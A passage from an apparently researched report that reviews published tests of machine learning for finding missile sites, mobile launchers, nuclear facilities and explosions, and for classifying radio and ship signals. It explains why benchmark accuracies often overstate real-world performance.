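The paper's best-known figure is an 81-fold speed-up. To calculate it, the researchers excluded about 5,120 square kilometres that the students had searched but for which the available images were too coarse for the network. They estimated that this area had taken the students 2.7 hours and subtracted that from the students' total, leaving 57.2 hours, or 3,432 minutes. Dividing this by 42.3 minutes gives 81.

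This calculation counts only human time. Preparing the data and training the network took about 23 hours, and running it over the region took another 13 on four graphics processors, not counting the time to cut up the images. SpaceNews reported that the computer had searched the whole area in less than an hour, mistaking the novices' time for the machine's. Human time is probably the right measure for an agency short of analysts. In a crisis, the delay before the first candidate appears also matters, although hardware has become much faster since 2017.

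There were only 16 sites, so each miss lowered recall by about six percentage points. The novices' individual recall ranged from 69 to 94 per cent. Nobody tested novices without the software or the 700-hour students with it, so differences between the two groups may account for some of the result. However, the novices had less experience, so the comparison is unlikely to have favoured the software.

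Everyone who used the software missed at least one site. Analysts missed one site because the software never showed it to them. The network had detected it with 99.999 per cent confidence, but the clustering step discarded it as a stray because no neighbouring chip passed the threshold.

Marcum and colleagues stressed that their analysts were not professionals, and expected new difficulties in extending the method to dozens of object types. They pointed out that a single picture often can't show whether a site is active, because crews routinely move the missiles between sites or store them nearby. They had also excluded 361 sites from their worldwide collection because the launch pads did not fit inside the network's window.

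Three years later the Missouri group tried to shorten the list of candidates. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculated that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy would still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to judge so many chips. They warned that analysts would tire of the errors and stop trusting the software. A newer network reduced the 2,079 candidates to 354 without losing any of the 16 sites. The researchers then trained separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and ran them on each candidate. One way of combining the results kept all 16 sites with 39 false alarms, and another kept 15 with 11. Because they had tried more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites, the best figures probably overstate the method's performance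 a little, but the improvement is too large to be mostly luck.

### Why mobile launchers are harder

Surface-to-air missile sites defend against aircraft and are mostly not nuclear targets. They are well suited to automated detection because they are large (up to 250 metres across in this test), have a recognisable layout and do not move. Curt Davis, a co-author of both Missouri papers, told SpaceNews that finding North Korea's mobile ballistic missile launchers was "a harder problem" because they can be hidden in a cave and brought out only to fire.

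Launchers are hard to find partly because they are small. In an image with one-metre pixels, a launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 60 pixels, whereas a site 250 metres across fills a square of 62,500. Finer images help but add to the work. Cannaday and colleagues looked for launcher vehicles in image chips 32 metres on a side. Covering the 2017 search area with chips that small, at the same overlap, would take about 1.3 billion chips instead of 20 million, with many more chances for false alarms.

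A launcher can also drive away after the satellite has passed, so a correct detection goes out of date, and tracking the vehicle afterwards is a separate problem. Tunnels, sheds, trees and netting can hide it completely, and more training cannot help a model detect a launcher that does not appear in the image.

Good examples are scarce as well. Cannaday and colleagues collected 2,733 pictures of launcher vehicles, and their detector scored an F1 above 99 per cent on held-back examples. But all the vehicles were at Chinese air-defence sites, and the researchers ran the detector only inside places the first network had flagged. When they added pictures of empty launch pads and missiles as counter-examples, the score fell slightly and the detector ranked real sites no better. They suspected that this amounted to training the network to ignore the pad, which a launcher on a forest road would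 not have, and concentrate on the smaller object.

Mobile targets vary widely. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an algorithm with an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. The paper treats airliners as one important class, but identifies excavators and graders as especially small and difficult to recognize. Missile launchers are larger than excavators, but their crews try to avoid detection.

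### New places and radar images

Detectors can work in places they were not trained on. Lockheed Martin, the US arms company, trained one on 12,214 oil and gas fracking wells in Pennsylvania, New Mexico, Canada and Russia, after people spent 404 hours labelling the images. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the detector on part of North Dakota, which was not in the training data. Recall was 0.90 and precision 0.85, about the same as in the training regions. The variety of the training data probably helped. The task was also fairly easy, because fracking wells are not hidden and the test area had 44 of them in 120 square kilometres, roughly 2,000 times the density of missile sites in the Missouri search.

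Tests on radar images have produced much worse results. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radio echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for watching launchers, but the images are speckled, and the same vehicle can look very different from another angle.

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles, and networks now score about 99 per cent on its standard ten-vehicle test. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each image, leaving only a thin border of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Each type of vehicle had its own kind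 of background in both the training and test images, so the network could learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

Shaya then used a newer and larger collection, introduced in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The network was trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network received | Accuracy on training scenes (%) | Accuracy on new scenes (%) |
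|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. In new scenes the network did better without the background, which means that what it had learned about the ground made its results worse there.

A change of viewing angle caused a similar drop. When the steepness of the radar's view differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, average accuracy was 57 per cent, and at 45 degrees it was 26 per cent. Adding training images of most vehicle types at the test angle reduced accuracy on the remaining types from 22 per cent to 9 per cent, because the network mostly mistook them for the types in those images. An intelligence service with many pictures of old launchers and few of a new one could have the same problem.

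These percentages do not estimate how many missile launchers a military system would find. The test was easier than searching a landscape because every picture already contained a vehicle, but harder than picking out one very large military vehicle because it required telling apart 40 models of car, bus and truck. The result is still relevant to military systems because it shows that accuracy can be high in familiar scenes (97 per cent) and low in new ones (23 per cent).

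### Foundation models and models that use language

Foundation models might ease the shortage of examples, since a few dozen labelled launchers might be enough to adapt one. Results from 2025 and 2026 only partly support this idea. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), which compares models across 19 datasets, found that no single model did best on every task. Models trained on ordinary photographs did best on high-resolution images, the kind most useful for finding vehicles, while models trained on satellite data did better on tasks such as monitoring crops, which rely on wavelengths the eye can't see. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) reports that foundation models do not consistently beat networks trained for one task, and that new regions remain difficult.

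Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 17 per cent on the new scenes and relied on the background even more than the ordinary network. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that a model learns a lot about terrain when it is trained to fill in missing parts of radar images. The collection's official tests put SARATR-X slightly ahead of the ordinary network, so the ranking depends on how researchers train the models. Both models scored low in both sets of tests.

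Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, would let an analyst search for an object by describing it. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five text-prompted detectors that had learned mainly from ground-level pictures, without further training. The best reached an F1 of 27.6 per cent over 80 categories, with 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 false ones, and missed three-quarters of the objects. Its F1 was 53 per cent on one collection of pictures and 12 per cent on another. Much of the difficulty was in telling similar categories apart. Another detector did about 15 times better when given only the names of objects in the picture, but it still missed more than nine in ten.

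*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 28 tasks. The models did well at some broad tasks, such as recognising the type of scene, but were weak at locating objects precisely. Their answers got worse when the image was noisy or blurred, or when the task involved radar. Many of the models built for satellite imagery relied more on the wording of the question than on the image. General-purpose models have improved quickly since March, so the strongest would probably score higher today.

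*XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, tested models on 405 complete radar scenes averaging 7,153 pixels on a side, whereas earlier tests mostly used small cut-outs. Both general and specialised models still struggled to make out small targets. Shrinking one of these scenes to 1,000 pixels on a side reduces a vehicle 20 pixels long to fewer than three, while cutting the scene into pieces removes the surroundings that help to identify objects.

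*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 115 models relevant to radar images and found that language models built specifically for radar had no clear advantage over those trained on a mixture of satellite data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of publicly available labelled radar images. Their team, like Jiang's, works at China's National University of Defense Technology, so at least one Chinese military university is studying the problem and publishing the weaknesses.

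Chen and colleagues compared published scores instead of rerunning all the models, which is risky because published scores for the same model can differ widely in this field. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark with nominally the same method. The scores agreed closely in most cases, but in 47 they differed by at least five percentage points. For mapping cashew plantations, one paper gave a model a score of 30 and another gave the same model 62. Corley and colleagues, who say their own work has added to the confusion, called for a shared testing tool. *geo-eval-harness* (2026) now provides one, but it will help only if most groups use it.

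### Nuclear facilities and artificial pictures

There are few nuclear facilities to train a neural network on. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, started with 338 power reactors and got 242 usable sites. They trained their network to tell reactors from hydroelectric dams, gas-fired power stations and electrical substations. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, 2022) reports that the network recognised reactors 98 per cent of the time and occasionally mistook them for dams or substations.

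The long-term aim was to find undeclared facilities, which is much harder because power reactors are large and their locations are public, whereas a secret enrichment plant could look like any other industrial building. Elliott calls the results encouraging but in need of rigorous testing, and lists "looks can be deceiving" among the known problems. The laboratory also compared pictures taken on different dates. At one American plant, the differences over eleven days included clouds, parked cars and a settling basin, so software that reported every change would mostly waste an inspector's time.

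*Aperture* (2026) presents a way to find rare facilities without labelled pictures of them. It describes each type of industrial site in words, as a set of visible parts, and uses a general-purpose vision-language model to search for those parts. The search covers several scales because a storage tank shows up in a view of the whole site, but a thin flare stack needs a close-up. Cannaday and colleagues also used parts, but had to collect thousands of examples to train a detector for each part.

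Researchers have also tried to generate the missing images. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) used 202 real images of 185 nuclear power plants to adapt a text-to-image program. In some versions, the researchers first built a plant in a video-game engine and gave the program its outlines or a depth map, so that the layout stayed fixed while the text changed the season, time of day or landscape. They used only three layouts, so these images vary much more in scenery than in plant design. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) also tried working from six variations of a single plant, Neckarwestheim in Germany.

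Synthetic images that look real to people may still be poor training data. A detector could learn quirks of the generated images that don't appear in images of real plants, much as Shaya's networks learned features of the ground around the vehicles. Researchers can test this by training one detector with the synthetic images and one without, then running both on real sites that neither has seen. Synthetic images are safer for exercises with human players, the purpose of *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), because a player's mistake does not affect a detector. The same techniques can produce fakes, and geographers were already warning about false satellite imagery in 2021.

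### Decoys and what benchmarks leave out

Decoys can cause false alarms, concealment can cause misses, and someone who tampers with the images or the data can cause either. Fu and colleagues' test used the kind of noise and blur that weather and sensors ordinarily produce. An opponent would presumably cause more errors, because an opponent can look for whatever makes a particular detector fail.

Most benchmarks contain no such opponent. Many also use small, pre-checked images, and Corley and colleagues warn that scores on these may not predict the accuracy of a complete map. Scores can also be too high when the training and test images come from neighbouring places. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) criticises radar researchers for relying on single accuracy figures, which do not show how well a method works in new conditions.

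Even the Missouri search, which covered a whole region and timed human analysts, used an existing mosaic of good archive images. It did not test how soon a satellite could photograph the area, whether clouds would block the view, or whether the target would still be there by the time an analyst spotted it.

Public tests could also understate what governments can do. Intelligence agencies have far more images than universities, including secret ones, and staff who have spent their careers labelling them. These resources would help most with the shortage of examples and with unfamiliar angles, but they would not help detect a launcher in a tunnel.

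Recall is also an average over targets, so it does not measure the chance of finding all of them, which a disarming strike would require. If a detector had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 launchers, and its misses were independent, its chance of finding all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

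## Tests of signal recognition in heat, ground vibration, radio and underwater sound

A missile leaving its silo, an underground explosion, a radar and a submarine all give off energy that a sensor can record without taking a picture. Published tests of software that recognises such sources often report accuracies above 95 per cent. Accuracy tends to fall, sometimes by half, when the software is tested on ships, mines or days that were absent from its training data.

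### From a recording to a label

A hydrophone, or underwater microphone, that measures pressure 20,000 times a second records a five-second clip as 100,000 numbers. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) cut such clips into overlapping windows of 512 numbers, each about a fortieth of a second long, and calculated each window's energy at each frequency. Placed side by side, the results form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. Engines and propellers produce steady tones, which appear as horizontal lines. A neural network already trained on ordinary photographs then sorted the spectrograms by ship type.

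A longer window separates closer tones but gives less precise timing. A window of T seconds can separate tones about 1/T hertz apart, so these short windows blur tones less than about 39 hertz apart. A one-second window separates tones one hertz apart but can't show when within that second a sound began.

How well signal recognition works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the wanted signal divided by the strength of everything else the sensor picks up. Engineers usually measure strength as power and express the ratio in decibels, as 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power). At 10 decibels the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal.

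The simplest detectors ignore the signal's shape. A seismic station compares the average amplitude over a short, recent window with the average over a longer one, and triggers when the ratio passes a threshold, as Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains. A matched filter looks for one known waveform instead. It slides a stored copy, the template s, along the recording x, multiplies the two point by point and adds up the products:

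y(t) = Σ s(k) · x(t + k)

Where the recording contains the same waveform, the products add up, while random noise mostly cancels. Over N independent measurements, the signal total grows in proportion to N, but the noise total grows only in proportion to √N. After 10,000 measurements, a signal that started a tenth as large as the noise is ten times as large (0.1 × √10,000 = 10). Kitov reports that templates can find signals about that weak in computer-generated noise, but real ground noise is less random and cancels less well.

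A matched filter can work from a single good example but recognises little else. A trained classifier usually needs thousands of examples, but it may recognise a previously unrecorded ship if the ship sounds enough like others of its type.

### Heat from launches

The plume of a large missile is so bright that it is easy to detect. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) assumes a plume that radiates 10⁷ watts per steradian, a unit of solid angle, towards a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up. Dividing by the square of the distance gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ watts per square metre at the sensor, which is 780,000 times the assumed sensor noise. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm in a million decisions, the calculated chance of detection is practically 100 per cent. For the airframe of an SR-71, a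 very fast spy plane, it is 99.9 per cent, and for a civilian jet it is close to zero.

At a rate of one false alarm per million checks, a sensor that checked a million pixels every second would average one false alarm per second. Designers can set the threshold far higher for something as bright as a missile plume, but that only removes false alarms caused by the sensor's own noise, which is the only noise this ratio includes. Reflected sunlight, fires and space launches are real sources of light and heat, and the software has to tell them apart from an attack.

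No government appears to have published error rates for machine learning on this task. The nearest public equivalent is wildfire detection, because weather satellites in geostationary orbit also search for hot spots in the infrared. The standard method compares each spot with its surroundings, then applies rules to discard sun glint and hot surfaces, according to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026). Even so, *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) cites earlier findings of high false alarm rates in both the American and the European fire products. The paper's aim is to use machine learning to reduce false alarms while finding more small fires.

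The on-orbit project is closer to real use than most tests. Its researchers kept their models under a megabyte, small enough to run on the satellite, and scored them on the full set of test pixels, in which fire is extremely rare. But a fire can burn for hours in one place, while a missile's motors burn for a few minutes as it moves, so the fire studies are more informative about false alarms than about missed launches.

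Matched filters and machine learning also work well together. Analysts find methane leaks by comparing the spectrum of infrared light from the ground with the gas's known absorption pattern. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) found that this matched filter alone gave too many false alarms. The researchers fed its output to machine-learning models to propose plumes, then checked each one against a physical model of how the gas absorbs light. In two years of archived data from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, the combination found 157 methane releases that earlier searches had missed, and it far outperformed machine learning alone. Missile warning could plausibly use the same design, since it already has rules describing a ballistic path.

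### Explosions and earthquakes

Seismology offers the most relevant tests, because its archives include real nuclear explosions. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves (S-waves). An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mostly compression waves (P-waves), which arrive first. Analysts have long used the ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude to tell explosions from earthquakes, but it becomes unreliable when events are small or close to the station.

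Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained neural networks on recordings from the north-western United States to separate earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as avalanches, and noise. The two best networks correctly classified 94 and 92 per cent of 8,000 test recordings. To imitate daily operations, the researchers then ran a test on 10,000 recent events, including weak signals and incomplete station coverage. The network that had scored 94 per cent found 93 per cent of the explosions, and 98 per cent of the events it labelled as explosions were correctly labelled.

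That is a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. But explosions made up a third of the test events. If they made up one in a hundred, the same error rates would give roughly as many false alarms as correctly identified explosions. The test also relied on analysts' judgements of which events were explosions, and they based these partly on whether an event happened near a known quarry.

The same network did poorly on less familiar events. It often mistook avalanches and landslides from around the world for explosions, and explosions less than 50 kilometres from the sensor for surface events. The other network, which had scored slightly lower on home data, did better on these events. Adding examples of both kinds of event to the training data improved the results for landslides but worsened them for nearby explosions.

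Kharita and colleagues also tested an older technique, the random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. The hour of the day was its most useful input, because quarries blast during working hours. Using the hour makes sense for a regional earthquake catalogue, but a government hiding a nuclear test could carry it out at any time.

*An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture* (Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava, 2026) describes a network that combines the raw seismic waveform and spectrograms with two physical measures, total energy and the ratio of vertical to horizontal motion. The network labelled 97.6 per cent of 900 recordings correctly and mistook 8 of 300 earthquakes for blasts. The researchers had removed every earthquake and blast recording with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, and all the data came from one region.

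The network also made no errors on 300 recordings of noise. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on that many recordings (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A station that cut its data into 90-second recordings would produce 960 a day, so that error rate would cause nearly ten false alarms daily.

The most direct evidence comes from real nuclear tests. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, used seismograms from past underground tests, many of them from the same few sites. To stop the software from learning to recognise the sites, they kept the explosions used for training separate from those used for testing. Accuracy was about 90 per cent. An earlier version, described in *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, scored over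 95 per cent after the researchers excluded weak signals. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the stricter separation may account for only part of the gap.

Statistical methods without neural networks can also be accurate. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* describes one that raised accuracy on known US tests from 82 to 99 per cent. The method also correctly classified North Korean tests that earlier models had got wrong, according to the magazine Eos, but it still mistook a couple of explosions for earthquakes.

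Seismic classifiers can also lose accuracy at new sites. *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden. A network trained on these recordings reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, while the traditional P/S amplitude ratio and a network trained on recordings from the United States both fell below 90 per cent. The American-trained network may have done worse because of differences in the geology or in the explosions, since the American ones were single charges near the surface, while the Swedish miners fired theirs in sequence more than 800 metres down. A state's first test at a new site could differ from the training data in both respects.

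### Templates, earthquakes and a disputed test

Matched filters can find much smaller explosions if a template exists. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that earthquakes could not effectively hide the signals of explosions. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) tested this conclusion in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, using recordings of explosions in Nevada. They scaled the waveforms down to imitate smaller explosions, added them to real ground recordings at chosen times and ran the detector. It found a 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time in ordinary background noise but only 37 per cent during earthquake signals.

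The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) considers earthquakes that happened within about 100 seconds and 250 kilometres of an explosion. When signals from repeating natural events, such as an earthquake swarm, masked one another in a similar way, detection fell from 92 to 16 per cent. This is among the more realistic tests because the noise is real and the researchers know exactly when each explosion should appear. However, the template came from the same place as the explosion it had to find, which made detection easier. Other evidence, such as radioactive particles in the air, could still reveal a masked nuclear test.

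In February 2026, US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, confirmed that its sensors had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said the events were far below the network's threshold for identifying explosions, about 500 tonnes of TNT, and that the seismic data alone could not determine their cause.

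Kitov searched three days of the network's data around that date for signals resembling 76 earlier events in the region, which includes China's Lop Nor test site. He set each station's threshold to allow about one trigger a minute and kept only groups of triggers whose timing fitted a single source. This left 30 candidate events, compared with one in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that mining and other industry caused them. No analyst had yet reviewed the candidates, so some may not be real events. More sensitive software can add many small events to the list without establishing their causes.

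*Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, a poster from Lawrence Livermore, reports 98 per cent accuracy. It says that false positives in this work are "mere annoyances" but missed explosions are unacceptable. That view is reasonable if an analyst checks each alert before anyone acts on it, but less so if an ambiguous signal can lead to a public accusation, and it would be dangerous in missile warning.

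### Radio transmitters

Radars, missile test transmitters and command links can all be detected by their radio signals. Encryption hides a message's content but not the signal's frequency, timing or shape. Software can use these to identify the type of transmitter, or try to identify the individual device from the effects of tiny flaws in its circuits. Identifying individual devices would be more useful for surveillance, because it could link today's transmission to one sent last week by the same launcher's radio.

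Conditions between the transmitter and the receiver can mask the small hardware flaws that distinguish one radio from another. Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues recorded 20 radios with nominally identical circuits for *Exposing the Fingerprint* (2020). The effects of the radio channel, such as reflections off surrounding objects, cut a neural network's accuracy in identifying the radios from 85 per cent to 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Correcting the signal for the distortion restored some of the accuracy. A more sensitive receiver, quantum or otherwise, would not remove the distortion, and no receiver can identify a launcher by its radio signals if the crew keeps its radios off.

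Like most such tests, this one measured how often the network picked the right device from a fixed list. It therefore gives no false alarm rate for transmitters not on the list, which would be most of them in real surveillance.

### Ships heard underwater

Two public collections have dominated research on ship sounds. ShipsEar has about three hours of audio from 90 recording sessions. DeepShip has 47 hours from 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) scored 99.1 per cent on a version of ShipsEar already divided into 1,778 training clips and 445 test clips, but they doubted the result.

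The clips last five seconds, so an average recording yields about 25. Dividing them at random would put clips from nearly every recording in both the training and test sets. Clips from the same recording share the same ship, speed, distance, weather and microphone, so a network can score well by recognising the recording instead of the type of ship. Soti and colleagues could not check whether this had happened, because the collection no longer shows which recording each clip came from. They cite another team that kept all clips from each ShipsEar recording in the same set and scored between 64 and 70 per cent, though with different models.

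The same ship can appear in several recordings, so Hashemi and colleagues separated the ships as well as the recordings. They repeated the comparison on DeepShip, VTUAD and their own collection, UniqueShip. The first two rows below come from Soti and colleagues' paper, and the rest come from Hashemi and colleagues' paper.

| Collection | What training and test data could share | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
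| ShipsEar | Possibly clips of the same recording | 99.1 |
| ShipsEar | No recordings | 64.0–70.3 |
| DeepShip | Ships, in different recordings | 71.0 |
| DeepShip | No ships | 58.8 |
| VTUAD | Ships and neighbouring clips | 88.8 |
| VTUAD | No ships | 41.6 |
| UniqueShip | Ships | 82.6 |
| UniqueShip | No ships | 66.5 |

On DeepShip, Soti and colleagues used separate recordings for training and testing, but allowed the same ships to appear in both. Their best F1 score was 0.72. Hashemi and colleagues obtained almost the same score, 0.70, when the training and test data had ships in common, but only 0.56 when they did not. So the test that Soti and colleagues used was probably too easy, even though they designed it to be strict.

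Published DeepShip scores reach 95 per cent or more. When Soti and colleagues tried to reproduce one of them, their network classified 99 per cent of the training clips correctly but only 62 per cent of the others. They could not isolate one cause because the original paper left out several details. Such omissions are widespread, and *DEMONet* (2024) notes that most earlier studies did not disclose how they had divided their data.

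In UniqueShip, doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio added only about one. If that trend continued, raising accuracy from 66.5 to 90 per cent would take about nine more doublings, which would require well over a million vessels. A better method is more likely to close the gap, although a larger network did not help in Soti and colleagues' tests.

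The UniqueShip, DeepShip and VTUAD recordings all come from the Strait of Georgia in western Canada, so even the strict scores don't measure performance in another sea. Sound also travels differently as water temperature changes with the seasons. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) describes a test closer to naval practice, in which a model is trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones. Almost 60 per cent of the test samples came from ships that were new to the model, so it would be unclear whether the ships or the conditions had caused a low score.

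Navies that track submarines often want to know whether they have heard a particular vessel before. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) tested software on this task with 40 ships, comparing each recording with recordings of other passages. The software's first choice was the right ship 25 per cent of the time. A traditional method that compares engine and propeller tones scored 26 per cent, and combining the two gave 35 per cent. This is well above chance, and Tyagi reasonably concludes that the software could give an analyst a shortlist but not identify a ship by itself. The scores were 16 to 21 points higher before Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage.

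Submarines are harder to recognise by sound than these ships. Hashemi and colleagues used recordings of single ships within two kilometres of the microphone, and took the labels from the identification signals that ships broadcast. Submarines are built to be quiet, and on patrol they stay far from known microphones if they can and broadcast no such signals. Navies have secret recordings, but these would help least in recognising a rival's newest submarine.

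### Training for an attack that has never happened

Government archives hold extensive data on individual events that would make up a nuclear attack. US satellites observe missile launches every day, and states have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests. The archives have no data on a full attack, in which hundreds of missiles would rise together while the attacker jammed radars and attacked satellites.

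Even nuclear tests provide a small set of recordings by the standards of machine learning. *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes a training set with 3,523 recordings of nuclear explosions and 149,326 of earthquakes. Barama and Kong enlarged the nuclear set by using each recording three times with the wave's arrival shifted, much as the Missouri researchers enlarged their set of missile site pictures.

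Researchers can also set off chemical explosions, which are a reasonable substitute for small underground nuclear ones, though nothing comparable exists for a massed missile attack. In the DAG-4 experiment, US scientists recorded a chemical explosion with seismic and sound sensors. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset* describes how an analyst then catalogued 485 events in the recordings by hand, so that others could practise on something like a real monitoring task.

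The remaining option is simulation. A computer can generate any number of attacks with different missiles, weather and sensor failures, but a network trained on them learns the programmers' assumptions about the enemy. The physics can also be uncertain. Carmichael told the Seismological Society of America that there were "too many unknowns" to simulate the high-frequency signals of small explosions accurately, so his team rescaled real signals instead. The same approach could work for missile warning, with real plumes inserted into real satellite recordings. Each missile would have the right brightness and background, but people would still have to guess how many missiles there would be, in what pattern, and what the attacker would do to the sensors.

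Anomaly detection needs no attack data. Developers train a model only on normal recordings, and the software flags whatever differs from them by more than a set amount. This could catch a new type of missile that a classifier would assign to a familiar category. But unusual events are not necessarily hostile. A detector that flagged the strangest minute in every 100,000 would raise about five alerts a year per sensor, and so far none of them would have been a nuclear attack. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to prompting an analyst to investigate than to confirming an attack.

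Developers can measure how often new software raises false alarms by running it on old recordings, but no archive can provide the corresponding figure for missed attacks. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms come less than once every ten years on average would take thirty years of recordings with no false alarms, from sensors similar to the current ones. If they came at random at exactly that rate, the chance of none in thirty years would be 5 per cent (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

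## Calculations of what combining sensors gains

A warning centre that doubts one sensor can check it against another. If the two make their mistakes independently, very few false alarms will get past both. The exact number depends on the sensors' error rates, which governments keep secret, so the calculations below use invented rates. They show what the assumptions imply and which ones matter most, but not how well any real system works.

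### From separate reports to one estimate

Data fusion software first puts every report on the same clock and map. A long-range missile travels at about 7 kilometres a second once its motors burn out, so a clock error of one second misplaces it by about 7 kilometres. Reports also arrive at different times, so the software uses a model of how the object moves to estimate where each report would place it at the same moment. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) illustrates how much such a model can narrow an estimate. An object that was in Shanghai an hour ago could now be anywhere if nothing is known about how it moves, but an aeroplane must still be in east Asia, and one that has been flying west is probably near Wuhan.

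The next step is association, working out which reports concern the same object. A Pentagon official quoted in Warrior Maven's *Pentagon Seeks New AI Enabled Tech to Destroy Enemy ICBMs* warned that uncoordinated systems "may think there are 12 missiles" when they are all looking at one. The usual test compares the gap between two reports with the sensors' typical errors. Suppose a satellite's typical error is 2 kilometres and a radar's is 1 kilometre. The typical gap between their reports of one missile is then √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 kilometres. Reports 3 kilometres apart could easily be of the same missile, but reports 15 kilometres apart almost certainly are not.

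When missiles fly close together, several pairings may pass this test. One older statistical method, joint probabilistic data association, gives each possible pairing a probability and adjusts each track using an average of the reports, weighted by those probabilities. Another, multiple hypothesis tracking, keeps the competing pairings until later reports make it possible to choose between them.

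Once the software has matched the reports, it averages them to update the estimate, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the combined error σ follows from 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². For the satellite and the radar, the combined error is about 0.9 kilometres, slightly smaller than the radar's error alone.

A second sensor often helps more if it measures something different. Durrant-Whyte (2001), in *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, imagines a sensor that detects targets well but cannot tell two types apart. If it reports a type 1 target twice, the chance that a target is there reaches 98 per cent, but the two types remain equally likely. If the second report comes instead from a sensor that is good at telling types apart, the chance of a type 1 target rises to 69 per cent, but the chance of any target being there is lower, at 85 per cent. Infrared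 satellites and radars complement each other in a similar way, because the satellite detects the launch early and the radar measures where the missile is going.

Finally, the software passes on the estimate with its uncertainty and a record of the observations used. Without that record, the next centre could count one observation twice. The US system has to guard against double counting because it sends warning messages over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. According to Hayes, the receiving centre deletes the second copy. STRATCOM's list of reporting errors includes the "double release", in which one unit reports a single missile under two track numbers.

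The instruction also repeatedly requires warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this is often misleading, since real information is usually degraded. The requirement could also discourage people from reporting uncertainty, because a crew that must give a clear verdict has little reason to report a 9 per cent chance.

### What machine learning adds

Older fusion methods mostly compare positions, directions and speeds, using probabilities that engineers specify. A neural network can also learn from examples which details of a radar echo or a heat signature show that two reports describe the same object. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) cites uses of deep learning in every part of tracking, including detecting objects, predicting their motion and matching reports.

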